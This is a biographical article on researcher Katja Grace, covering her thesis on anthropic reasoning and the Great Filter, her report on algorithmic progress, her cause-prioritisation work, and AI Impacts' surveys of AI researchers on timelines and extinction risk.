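# Katja Grace: from a thesis on anthropic reasoning to AI Impacts

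## Education and the honours thesis on the Great Filter

Katja Grace researches the future effects of artificial intelligence. In 2014 she and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, founded AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence on when and how advanced AI will arrive. She is its lead researcher. TIME's *Katja Grace* (2024), a profile in the magazine's list of the hundred most influential people in AI, credits her with giving outsiders some sense of what AI researchers expect, through a survey of more than 2,700 of them. Before her work on AI surveys, Grace wrote a student thesis on whether the fact that we exist but see no sign of alien life should make people expect human extinction more than they do.

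Lifeboat Foundation's *Katja Grace*, an old, undated biography, lists a science degree from the Australian National University and past visiting fellowships at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Singularity Institute. It describes her as a student at the university's Fenner School of Environment and Society. Her own website, *Katja Grace*, lists her subjects as human ecology (the study of how people and their environments affect each other) and science communication. Her environmental training seems to have shaped her later interests. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she recalled leaving undergraduate study with the impression that the world would end if things were unsustainable. She then met people who told her to be concerned about AI instead.

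Grace told the podcast Clearer Thinking, in *Dealing with our "groupstruckness" and "boundedness"* (2022), that she had thought philosophy was probably not very good, so she decided to read a philosophy journal. She soon came across an article on the Sleeping Beauty problem. In this puzzle, an experimenter puts Beauty to sleep and flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the experimenter wakes her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, the experimenter wakes her on Monday, gives her a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wakes her again on Tuesday. The puzzle is what probability Beauty should give to heads when she wakes. Some philosophers answer one half, since the coin is fair and she has learned nothing new. Others answer one third, since only one of the three possible wakings happens if the coin lands heads. Grace at first found one answer obvious, then switched to the other, and now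 answers one third.

The puzzle led her to an honours thesis, the research project that completes an Australian honours degree. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, supervised it, though Grace was not officially in the philosophy department. Bibliographies list the thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), under the name Caitlin Grace. She told Clearer Thinking that she then went to graduate school in philosophy and dropped out. Neither the interview nor her website gives the university or the dates. No document supports the claim that she studied "logic and computation", which would point to the philosophy department at Carnegie Mellon University. The department's *Ph.D. Alumni* list, which covers doctorates up to 2023, does not include her, but that would be true whether she left early or studied elsewhere.

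### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the Great Filter in 1998 as a way of restating the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe has a vast number of stars but shows no sign of other civilisations. Hanson described a series of steps from a lifeless planet to simple life, complex life, intelligent life with technology, and finally a civilisation that spreads visibly across its galaxy. Nobody has seen such a civilisation, so at least one of the steps must be extremely improbable. The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever step or steps stop nearly all dead matter from reaching the end of the series.

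Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, revisit Hanson's original numbers, which popular accounts tend to leave out. Hanson had about nine hard biological steps, each a matter of trial and error, plus a suitable star and planet at the start and a civilisation that does not destroy itself at the end. If each of these eleven steps has a 1% chance, the chance of passing them all is 10^-22. The observable universe holds roughly 10^22 stars, so on these figures it should contain about one colonising civilisation, and the silence needs no further explanation.

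Hanson also showed that on planets that complete every hard step in time, the steps take about equally long, however much they differ in difficulty. The time a step took on Earth is therefore poor evidence of how hard it was. This weakens a later argument in the same review, where Wilman and colleagues suggest that the origin of life is an unlikely filter because life appeared fairly soon after liquid water did. Their more usual candidate for a filter in our past is the evolution of complex cells, although they note that biologists also dispute its improbability. The last step in the chain, a galaxy-wide expansion, would be visible without much searching. Some critics overlook this when they reject the whole idea because the search for other life has barely begun.

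If the filter lies behind us, humanity has already been through the improbable part, but if it lies ahead, something stops almost every civilisation that reaches roughly our stage. The obvious candidates are existential risks (risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential), such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. A late filter could also be nonviolent. For example, travel between stars might take more energy than any civilisation can spare. In 2008, the philosopher Nick Bostrom hoped that probes would find Mars sterile, because independent life there would show that the early steps are easy and leave more of the filter for later.

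### The argument from our own existence

Grace treats our existence as evidence, much as the discovery of life on Mars would be. This is anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions about the world from the fact that one exists as a particular observer in it. She first set out the argument in *SIA doomsday*, a post on her blog Meteuphoric dated 23 March 2010, using the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA). Under SIA, you weight each possible world by the number of observers in it whom you could be. If a fair coin decides whether one person comes into existence (tails) or two (heads), and you know only this and that you exist, then heads is twice as likely as tails. SIA generalises the one-third answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, and Grace warns in the post that many people reject it.

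The post describes a toy model with three planets and three stages of life, with humanity at the middle stage. The filter could be in any of three places, all equally likely at the outset, and in every case exactly one planet reaches the last stage.

| Position of the filter | Planets reaching stages 1, 2 and 3 | Total population | Population at our stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before stage 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
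| Between stages 1 and 2 | 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Between stages 2 and 3 | 3, 3, 1 | 7 | 3 |

Updating on existence alone gives the worlds relative weights of 3:5:7. Updating again on being at the middle stage gives 1:1:3. The probability that the filter is ahead of us therefore rises from one third to three fifths. *SIA doomsday* adds that with a realistic number of planets, the third world's relative weight would be enormous instead of 3.

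In a slightly larger example, two worlds are equally likely, and each has 1,000 planets and a filter that one planet in 1,000 passes. The filter comes before our stage in one world, leaving one civilisation like ours, and after it in the other, where 1,000 such civilisations exist. SIA weights the worlds 1 to 1,000, so the probability that the filter is still ahead is 1000/1001, or about 99.9%.

In the thesis, Grace asked whether this depends on SIA. SIA's main rival is the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), under which you weight each world by the *share* of its observers whom you could be, within a chosen group called the reference class. Suppose that each civilisation that passes the filter later has nine times as many observers as it had at our stage, and that the reference class includes everyone from our stage onwards. In the early-filter world, the single civilisation survives, so observers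 at our stage make up 1/10 of the total. In the late-filter world, 1,000 civilisations reach our stage and one survives, adding nine times its population at our stage, so the share is 1000/1009. Starting from even odds, the probability of a filter ahead is about 91%.

That figure depends on the assumptions. With a million times as many later observers instead of nine times as many, it rises to about 99.9%. If the reference class holds only observers at our own stage, the share is 1 in both worlds and SSA produces no update, so the probability stays at 50%. Suppose instead that the class also includes an earlier stage of creatures, equally numerous on each planet, and that all 1,000 planets reach this stage in both worlds, so that the early filter falls between them and us. The shares at our stage become 1/1010 and 1000/2009, and the probability of a filter ahead is 99.8%. *Anthropic principles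 agree on bigger future filters*, the post in which Grace summarised the thesis, describes the general pattern: SSA raises the odds of larger filter steps ahead and smaller ones behind, but only for steps between stages that fall at least partly inside the reference class.

Her third rule was Full Non-indexical Conditioning (FNC), with which the statistician Radford Neal had already obtained results similar to SIA's. Under FNC, you state everything you know impersonally, including the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists, and update on that. If each civilisation has a tiny chance of containing such a person, 1,000 civilisations are very nearly 1,000 times as likely to contain one as a single civilisation is, so the answer is again about 99.9%. The method has a problem when the universe is so large that someone with your memories would exist in either world, because the evidence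 then no longer distinguishes between them.

People often adopt SIA to escape the ordinary Doomsday Argument, but it strengthens the argument from the Great Filter. The Doomsday Argument applies SSA to humanity alone. If humans go on for very many generations, people alive now are a tiny share of all humans, so a short future becomes more probable than it seemed. SIA cancels this shift exactly, because worlds with long futures also hold more observers in total. Grace explained why the cancellation fails for the filter in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, a post expanded from a page of the thesis. SIA is equivalent to applying SSA and then multiplying by the world's total population. In the ordinary argument, every world has the same number of people in your position and only the number of others varies, so the weight is (1/total) × total = 1 everywhere. With the filter, the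 number of beings in your position varies too, so the weights differ between worlds. In the illustration above, they are (1/10) × 10 = 1 and (1000/1009) × 1009 = 1000.

The shift can also outweigh a strong prior belief. According to the thesis, someone who gave a one-in-a-billion chance to half the filter lying in our future, and otherwise expected at most one order of magnitude ahead, would become fairly confident of the large future filter under SIA. If the whole filter amounts to 22 orders of magnitude, as in Hanson's figures, then placing 11 of them in the future implies at least 10^10 times as many civilisations at our stage as placing at most one there. Multiplying that ratio by one in a billion still gives odds of at least ten to one in favour of the large future filter.

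Grace argues that we should raise our estimate of the risk of extinction so long as we are confident that one of the three rules is correct. She grants that at most one of them is, and does not try to settle which. This is a clever way to get a result out of an unresolved dispute, but the rules' agreement is weaker support than it would be if all three were independent. FNC mostly gives the same results as SIA, so there are effectively two rules. SSA can give anything from no update to a very large one, depending on the reference class, and nobody has found a principled way to choose that class. A person who leans towards SSA with a narrow class can accept every step of the thesis and remain about as worried as before.

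The update raises the probability only of dangers that would leave the sky quiet. As one reader commented on the summary post, "Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters". An AI that destroyed its makers and then expanded at great speed would be as visible as any other colonising civilisation, so the silence counts against such events being common. Another commenter concluded that dangers that could be filters should gain priority over those that could not, including AI, the field in which Grace later made her career.

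### Simulations and later work

Jay Olson and Toby Ord used the same reasoning in 2021 when they applied SIA to the speed at which civilisations expand. They imagine someone who thinks an ambitious civilisation is equally likely to be able to spread at 10% or 90% of the speed of light. Under SIA, that person becomes 99.9% confident in the slower speed, because slower expansion leaves room for about 1,000 times as many civilisations at the human stage to have arisen by now. That ratio is roughly what one would expect if the volume a civilisation occupies grows with the cube of its speed.

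The main objection to this line of thought was written up by the researcher Mark Xu from interviews with Carl Shulman. In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Xu accepts SIA for the sake of argument and begins by restating Grace's case in terms of two probabilities: that a star produces a civilisation like ours, and that such a civilisation expands. Since we see no other civilisations, the product of the two must be very small. SIA favours the highest possible value for the first, so the second must be low. For example, suppose the product must be about 10^-10 and the first probability could be anywhere between 10^-10 and 1, with each power of ten equally likely before the SIA update. After the update, nine tenths of the probability falls on values between 0.1 and 1. There is a limit to how far SIA can raise the first probability, because at some point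 we would expect to see other civilisations.

All this assumes that beings with our experiences live only on planets at our stage. But a civilisation that expanded might run computer simulations of its own past, and those could contain far more people with experiences like ours than all the young planets put together. Counting observers means counting the simulated ones too. Xu supposes that an expanding civilisation would produce a trillion times as many observers like us per galaxy as a scenario in which planets teem with life but none of it spreads beyond them. Other things equal, SIA then favours the expanding civilisation by a trillion to one. This implies that we are probably in a simulation, but supports no strong conclusion about late filters in the world outside it.

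In the earlier illustration, one civilisation gets through the filter in each of the two worlds. If that civilisation simulates a trillion civilisations that look just like ours from the inside, the early-filter world holds a trillion and one of these and the late-filter world holds a trillion and one thousand. The ratio is then almost even, so the 99.9% probability falls back to 50%.

Anyone who finds it absurd to conclude from an armchair that we live in a simulation can make the same objection to SIA. Bostrom does so with his "presumptuous philosopher" thought experiment. Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories of the cosmos, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because that theory is already a trillion times likelier. Xu argues that the filter argument depends on this kind of inference, so defenders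 of the argument cannot reject such inferences when they are applied to simulations. He and Shulman do not endorse SIA. They prefer Stuart Armstrong's approach, which is about what to decide rather than what to believe and is not among the three rules the thesis tested.

Grace has not fully answered the objection. She raised it herself in the 2022 interview with Clearer Thinking, as a complication that might make the argument fail, and said she had not thought through whether she agreed with it.

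Part of her argument still holds. If we assume we are not in a simulation, the simulated trillion drop out of both worlds, and the weights go back to 1 and 1,000. SIA gives that assumption very little probability, but somebody who thinks that choices matter far more outside a simulation than inside one could reasonably act on it. Being in a simulation would not be much comfort either. Simulating a young civilisation takes far fewer resources than simulating one that has filled a galaxy, so most simulated civilisations would probably end before they reached other stars.

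The dispute is still open, and astronomy is unlikely to settle it soon. Wilman and colleagues point out that with only one inhabited planet to study, nobody can calculate how improbable any of the steps was. Estimates of how often life begins vary by more than 200 orders of magnitude, according to work by Anders Sandberg and co-authors that Xu cites. When the data constrain so little, the conclusion depends mostly on the choice of anthropic rule, which philosophers still debate. *A stranger priority*, an Oxford thesis, compares SIA and SSA in its first chapter and treats the choice between them as important for how large a future humanity should expect. *Antropocentric Bias* argues that the method common to such puzzles is incoherent as probability theory and has no proper connection with selection effects as statisticians understand them. If this is right, Grace's conclusion fails to meet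 the condition she attached to it, that one of the leading rules is correct.

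## Research at MIRI and on charitable priorities, to 2014

The two institutes where Grace held her early visiting fellowships both studied the dangers of future technology. Bostrom founded the first, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), in 2005, and it closed on 16 April 2024. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history by Sandberg (2024), shows why a student of anthropic reasoning would go there. Bostrom had been working on the subject since before the institute opened, and Hanson was a research associate. In 2010 Sandberg, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published a paper on what they called the anthropic shadow. Nobody is left to record a catastrophe that kills all observers, so the historical record makes such catastrophes look rarer than they are.

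The second was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, called the Singularity Institute until 2013. It is a non-profit that works on the risks of AI more capable than people. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI cut back on public outreach in 2013 and moved towards mathematical research on how to make such an AI safe.

The exact dates of both fellowships are unclear, but the Lifeboat Foundation biography shows that they ended while Grace was still a student. The Singularity Institute began taking visiting fellows in June 2009, for stays of one week to three months, according to *Be a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute*, a call for applicants for summer 2010. Grace was therefore probably a fellow there in 2009 or 2010.

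She was a visiting fellow at MIRI again in 2013. On 13 March 2014 MIRI (2014) announced that it had hired her part-time to study forecasting questions. Her interviews from that month give her title as research assistant. *AI Researcher Katja Grace* (Kumar 2016), a grant profile, lists her as a research associate.

### How fast algorithms improve

Grace's main work as a visiting fellow was a report, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), on how quickly software improves. If AI comes to match human researchers, programs may take over the work of improving AI, and each better program could help build the next. People in the field call this feedback an intelligence explosion. MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* says the data is meant for "intelligence explosion microeconomics", the study of how much each round of improvement would contribute to the next.

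Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, so Grace looked at how people had improved ordinary algorithms. She reasoned that if algorithms reliably became twice as good in six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take that long too. The size of individual improvements also mattered, because large ones would make it easier for a small group to get far ahead of everyone else. She warned that past rates might be a poor guide, because AIs doing research could be more numerous and productive than human researchers and would probably attract more investment.

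SAT solvers, whose progress Grace measured, are programs that determine whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Mixed integer programming finds the best plan when some of the quantities must be whole numbers. Grace counts chess and Go as a single domain. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a player rated 100 points higher than an opponent wins about 64% of the time. In Go, a stone is one move's head start for the weaker player.

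| Area | Rate of improvement | Contribution of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 5–15% a year | Small, as competition hardware changed little |
| Chess programs | About 50 Elo points a year over four decades | About half, on very noisy estimates |
| Go programs | About one stone a year over three decades | About half |
| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
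| Factoring large numbers | About 5.5 more digits a year | Unclear |
| Mixed integer programming | Some algorithms doubled in speed each year | None, as the tests used fixed hardware |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, with some faster progress in vision | No overall estimate |

Overall, Grace concluded that gains from algorithms, counted in doublings, had been about 50–100% as large as gains from hardware. In the time hardware became 100 times faster, better algorithms made programs another 10 to 100 times faster.

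Her usual method was to subtract the progress that hardware alone would have produced from total progress. For chess, this requires knowing how many Elo points a faster computer adds. In 2008 a Swedish ratings list moved to machines with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average program gained 120 points. From other comparisons, Grace estimated that the 64-bit system added about 30 points and each doubling of the number of processors added 30 to 60. That leaves 0 to 30 points for doubling processor speed, compared with the usual chess forum figure of 60. If processor speed doubles every two years, faster processors account for 30 of the 50 points that programs gained each year using the forum figure, but at most 15 using Grace's range, so "about half" is a fair but uncertain summary.

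Running old and new programs on the same computer avoids the subtraction. The best chess program of 2006, Rybka 1.1, was about 200 points weaker than a later version of Rybka on equivalent hardware. The figure for mixed integer programming comes from a similar test, which compared versions of the CPLEX solver released between 1991 and 2007 on 1,852 real-world problems.

The record for factoring integers rose from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222, but Grace could not tell how much of the increase came from better algorithms. Nobody had limited how long a computation could take, and the computing time used to set the records had grown about ten-thousandfold since 1990.

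The SAT data are the most detailed, because the competitions they come from, in 2007, 2009 and 2011, published the time each solver took on each problem. For SAT, the headline figure of 5–15% a year looks too low. In Grace's own table, solving time fell by 19% a year for the 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that came up in consecutive competitions. For randomly generated problems, it fell by 12% a year at the easier end of each type and 29% at the harder end. The difference matters for her original question because solving time halves in a little over three years at 19% a year, which is within her range of half a year to five years, but takes more than six years to halve at 10%.

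She found that progress in chess, Go and factoring was fairly steady on the scale of a few years, with some exceptions. For example, almost all the improvement in the top chess ratings after 2006 came in one jump in 2008, when a new version of Rybka appeared. The author of Houdini, the leading chess program in 2013, credited open-source programs with much of its strength, but Grace found no general speed-up in the ratings that sharing code could explain.

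### Selection effects and later evidence

Grace warned that people tend to report on algorithms that have improved a lot. João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, had chosen problems to illustrate fast progress, and the time to solve one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996. Solving times for problems that competition organisers picked in advance did not fall nearly as much on average. Grace therefore trusted competitions more than retrospective accounts and treated many of her estimates as optimistic. Her physics figures, for instance, came from a document arguing for more support for large simulations. She thought an optimistic sample was still useful for estimating the high end of progress.

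A related bias affects what people measure. It is easier to test speech recognition in one fixed setting than in all the settings where people might want to use it, and developers work on whatever improves their test scores. Progress on well-defined measures therefore tends to exceed the progress people care about. On the forum LessWrong, in a discussion also titled *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, one commenter suggested that Grace had chosen the domains mostly because their data were easiest to get, "so as to start under the streetlight".

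Hanson, who had seen a draft, raised a deeper problem in *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*. Large companies make chips, while many small groups and individuals make algorithms, so he found it odd that the two had improved at such similar rates. His preferred explanation was that faster computers let people try out more ideas for algorithms. They could also make it practical to use known algorithms that needed bigger machines. In either case, subtracting the direct effect of hardware leaves a remainder that looks like independent progress in software but would have stopped without better chips. Hanson concluded that self-improving algorithms were less likely to make huge gains. This matters more for forecasting an intelligence explosion than an error in any one of Grace's rates.

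Her section on machine learning contains a good example of how hard it is to separate the contributions of hardware and software. It includes a 2013 email from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, about an image recognition contest the year before, in which Geoffrey Hinton's team had an error rate of 15% when everyone else had 25%. LeCun credited an old type of neural network, very efficient code for graphics processors, a large dataset and eight months of trying out tricks. The same section gives the computer scientist Ernest Davis's impression that the best programs for vision and language usually levelled off well below human ability. Grace reported both, but her summary of the field as one of steeply diminishing gains in accuracy held up poorly. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats her overall estimate "with low confidence" and notes that machine learning had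 since sped up.

*How quickly do algorithms improve?* (Gordon, 2021) describes a much larger, later study by Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson of MIT. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,110 research papers to trace the history of 113 families of algorithms, each family solving one problem. On large problems, 43% of the families had improved at least as fast as hardware did under Moore's law, the trend of exponential growth in computing power, and 14% had improved far faster than hardware. These results support Grace's finding that algorithms and hardware are of similar importance, but they also show wide variation around the average, since more than half the families fell behind Moore's law.

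Unlike Grace, Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms improve in large, infrequent steps. The average algorithm family in their study had eight algorithms, only a couple of which improved the family's efficiency. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study measured. Sherry and Thompson tracked an algorithm's guaranteed worst-case speed, which changes only when somebody finds a fundamentally better algorithm. Grace mostly tracked working programs, which can also improve through many small changes. Her measure seems closer to how a group of AI researchers would experience progress, although their sample was less exposed to the selection effects she described.

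### Cause prioritisation

In 2014 Grace carried out a similar quick survey of cause prioritisation, research that compares whole problem areas to find where money or work would do the most good. She called it a "shallow investigation", a term from the charity evaluator GiveWell. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher then at FHI, helped her, and they talked to eight people who knew the field. They asked how important cause prioritisation was, who was doing, funding or using it, and how someone could contribute.

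In her summary, *Cause overview* (2014), Grace estimated that cause prioritisation research might substantially influence at least several billion dollars of spending a year. She had found nine private funders, or groups of them, that seemed to care about cost-effectiveness. The Gates Foundation was by far the largest, at about $3.4 billion a year. Organisations working directly on public research of this kind had a combined budget of only about $3 million.

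To check whether the research had paid off so far, she looked at the Copenhagen Consensus Center, which asks economists to rank ways of tackling global problems. The center had spent very roughly $15 million in total. If its only achievement was to redirect $820 million, it would have broken even by making that spending 1.8% more valuable, a gain of about $15 million. Grace found this very plausible. But breaking even is a low bar, and she had not checked how strong the center's evidence was or how the money had moved. She concluded that cause prioritisation was likely enough to be valuable to deserve further investigation, and that it was among the top ways she would consider spending her own money.

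Christiano, then a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, made a more ambitious case in *Conversation with Paul Christiano on Cause Prioritization Research*, an email interview dated 26 March 2014. He thought cause prioritization research was a very strong contender for the best thing to be doing at the time. He would not have been surprised if philanthropy eventually became ten or a hundred times more effective. If so, much of the value of philanthropy in 2014 lay in moving towards that point, by building up knowledge and learning which methods work. On this view, a study can be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve that year's donations.

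Christiano also explained why he would compare causes before individual charities. It takes a long time to understand a field deeply enough to judge a charity in it, so a donor has to choose a field first. There are also too many charities to examine, and conclusions about any one of them go out of date. He answered the objection that funders ignore this sort of research by saying that the main obstacle was its quality. He was confident that funders would allocate at least a few million dollars a year on the basis of good arguments. He admitted that his views rested largely on abstract reasoning. His case is also hard to test because most of the promised benefit is far off.

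Grace most wanted to see a pilot study of indirect and long-term effects. It might examine, for example, whether giving cash to a person in a poor country makes the country develop faster or changes its population. Such findings could inform decisions about many causes and would stay useful for a long time, but people disagreed about whether anyone could obtain them. In her *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project*, Cotton-Barratt argued that better predictions were hard but feasible, partly because existing ones were so bad. He generally favoured numerical estimates, but thought that for long-run effects the best numerical models might be worse than qualitative arguments. He also worried that too much emphasis on the far future would lead people to dismiss the field.

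Both men supported the research Grace was assessing, and Cotton-Barratt's project was looking for funding, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of the research's value. Christiano's more modest practical advice was to take small questions about the promise of particular causes and do a solid job of collecting data and expert opinion on each. He and Grace applied much the same approach to the future of AI in the prioritisation project that became AI Impacts.

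That September Grace also announced an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI that far exceeds human ability. She ran it for MIRI on LessWrong. As she explained in *Superintelligence reading group*, participants would read about half a chapter a week, and she would post a summary with notes and questions for discussion. Newcomers and people who had not read the book were welcome. The first meeting was on 15 September 2014, and the series ran to 29 posts. The second post was on forecasting AI, and the sixth was on how fast an intelligence explosion might go, the question that motivated her report on algorithms.

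## Founding and leading AI Impacts

AI Impacts began in 2014 as an experiment in cause prioritisation. Grace and Christiano wanted to compare philanthropic causes by setting out the arguments for each in a structured form and improving them through repeated discussion. According to AI Impacts, they turned to AI when they realised how little anyone had researched its risks, or even written down the main considerations. Many decisions, including their own, depended on the subject, and they saw plenty of useful projects.

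At the same time they dropped the structured arguments as too fragile and replaced them with a "knowledge web", a network of pages that each cover one question or one body of evidence. If one step in a structured argument fails, everything that rests on it is in doubt, but a page on the price of computer hardware is useful even if other pages are wrong.

MIRI then received a donation specifically for the website and worked with both founders to move the old pages to a sturdier site and improve some of them, as MIRI's *An improved “AI Impacts” website* describes. Grace (2015) opened the project's blog on 9 January with *The AI Impacts Blog*, which set out two premises about human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly every intellectual task that people can. The first is that the details of its arrival matter, since having seven years to prepare is very different from having seventy. The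 second is that existing data and reasoning can substantially improve people's guesses about those details. She compared the site to a brief encyclopedia whose pages the authors would keep revising as new research and disagreements came in.

The opening post also explains how the authors chose what to work on. They took a question too big to answer directly, such as whether AI will pass human level in a sudden spurt, and looked for smaller questions that bear on it. These included whether AI software tends to progress in jumps, when any technology does, and why explosives did with nuclear weapons.

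Two grants followed in July 2015. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) reported $8,700 from FHI and $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that was distributing about $7 million from Elon Musk and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Together, the grants paid for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

### Hardware, predictions and historical jumps

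AI Impacts' posts from 2015 show the kind of work Grace did as its lead researcher. She estimated what hardware comparable to a human brain would cost, examined past AI predictions that MIRI had collected, and asked why people working on general AI expected it so soon. She wrote to a neuroscientist to ask how his field might contribute to AI. She also helped run workshops, including one with Hanson on how economics can help answer questions about the future.

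AI Impacts tried to work out when hardware would be good enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. People had often compared brains and computers by the number of calculations they perform. AI Impacts also estimated the brain's performance in traversed edges per second, a supercomputing benchmark for how quickly a machine can follow the links in a network.

In another project, Grace looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. She measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Nuclear weapons were the most extreme case. The power of explosives for a given weight had doubled less than twice in the previous 1,100 years, then doubled more than eleven times in one step. At one doubling every 550 years, eleven doublings would have taken about 6,000 years.

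The second example Grace gave Kumar was superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. The highest temperature at which they work rose from 4 to about 30 kelvin between 1911 and the 1980s, then reached 130 kelvin within seven years of a discovery in 1986. Grace counted this as close to 100 years of progress at once. At the earlier average pace, the rise from 30 to 130 kelvin would have taken nearly 300 years, so her figure presumably covers only the largest single step.

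Most of the other technologies she had studied by 2016 showed no jump, or one worth 10 to 30 years of progress. She concluded that big jumps are rare and that people should not expect them by default. Since she was looking for jumps, finding so few is fairly good evidence that they are uncommon. It is weaker evidence about AI, because those who expect a jump there have a specific reason. Algorithms do not need factories, so a lucky idea could in principle spread through the field almost at once.

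### What AI researchers expected in 2023

The project is best known for surveying AI researchers about the future of AI. It ran its first large survey in 2016, together with researchers at Yale and Oxford, and repeated it in 2022 and 2023 with almost the same questions. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) released the 2023 results as a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the journal version in October 2025.

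For the 2023 survey, the team wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, up from two venues in the 2022 survey. Of the roughly 20,000 people contacted, 2,778 took part, or about 15%, and many received $50 for it. To keep the survey short, the team put most questions to only a random subset of respondents.

The central question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to consider when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A separate group answered a nearly equivalent question about when machines could take over every *occupation*.

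| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of AI doing all tasks | Even chance of AI doing all occupations | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Share wanting more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% | 70% |

The date for all tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The date by which respondents saw a 10% chance moved much less, from 2029 to 2027. (TIME wrongly gives this shift as a decade.) Respondents also thought 33 of 39 more specific tasks, such as building a payment website from scratch, had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

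These dates depend heavily on how the question is framed. Half the respondents named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of success, which put all-task automation 17 years away. The other half gave the probability for fixed years, which implied 34 years. The date for automating all occupations is also about 70 years later than the date for all tasks, even though occupations are made up of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why this gap exists.

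In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reworked the 2023 data and found that the earlier, task-based date had been reported far more widely than the later, occupation-based one. Ben Weinstein-Raun, a co-author of the survey, announced the report on the AI Impacts blog in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The original analysis fits a curve to each person's answers and averages everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski combines the task and occupation answers and takes the median instead of the average. The result is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

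The same answers can therefore put the halfway date 26 years later. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining the two questions is an improvement, and has very little confidence that using the median is. Some doubt is reasonable, since 2073 is a compromise between two contradictory sets of answers and may not be anyone's actual view. The reanalysis is more useful for showing how widely the experts disagreed. A quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

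Assuming somebody would eventually build such machines, everyone divided 100% probability between five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, was 5% and the mean was 9%. Each respondent also got one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5% for this happening at all, 5% for it happening within 100 years, and 10% for it happening because people cannot control advanced AI. The last figure should not be higher than the first, because losing control is only one way it could happen. Different people answered each version, but the result is still a reason not to read much into the difference between 5% and 10%.

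In 2023, 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

All this describes opinion in October 2023. Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024, but its results were still "coming soon" a year later and do not seem to have appeared since. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a narrower milestone: AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date of 2030 from experts and 2028 from superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events.

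Views on the pace of development may also have changed. In the 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said a slower rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while 39% chose a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The questions were worded differently, and wording strongly affects answers in these surveys, so the two results do not show how far opinion has moved.

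### Does the survey exaggerate the risk?

News reports in January 2024 turned the extinction answers into a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Several researchers objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had read the questions and declined to take part. He pointed out that some require respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. The question with five outcomes does require this assumption, but the three questions on extinction do not, and their medians were no lower.

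Dietterich also doubted that many respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Grace more or less agrees. In an October 2025 reply to critics, AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she describes the answers as rough estimates that should prompt more serious study. She thinks they matter because they disprove the claim, often made before, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. She adds that policymakers have to act on somebody's guesses, and would otherwise use the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. This is a good defence of running the survey, but it doesn't justify headlines that present 5% as a measured risk.

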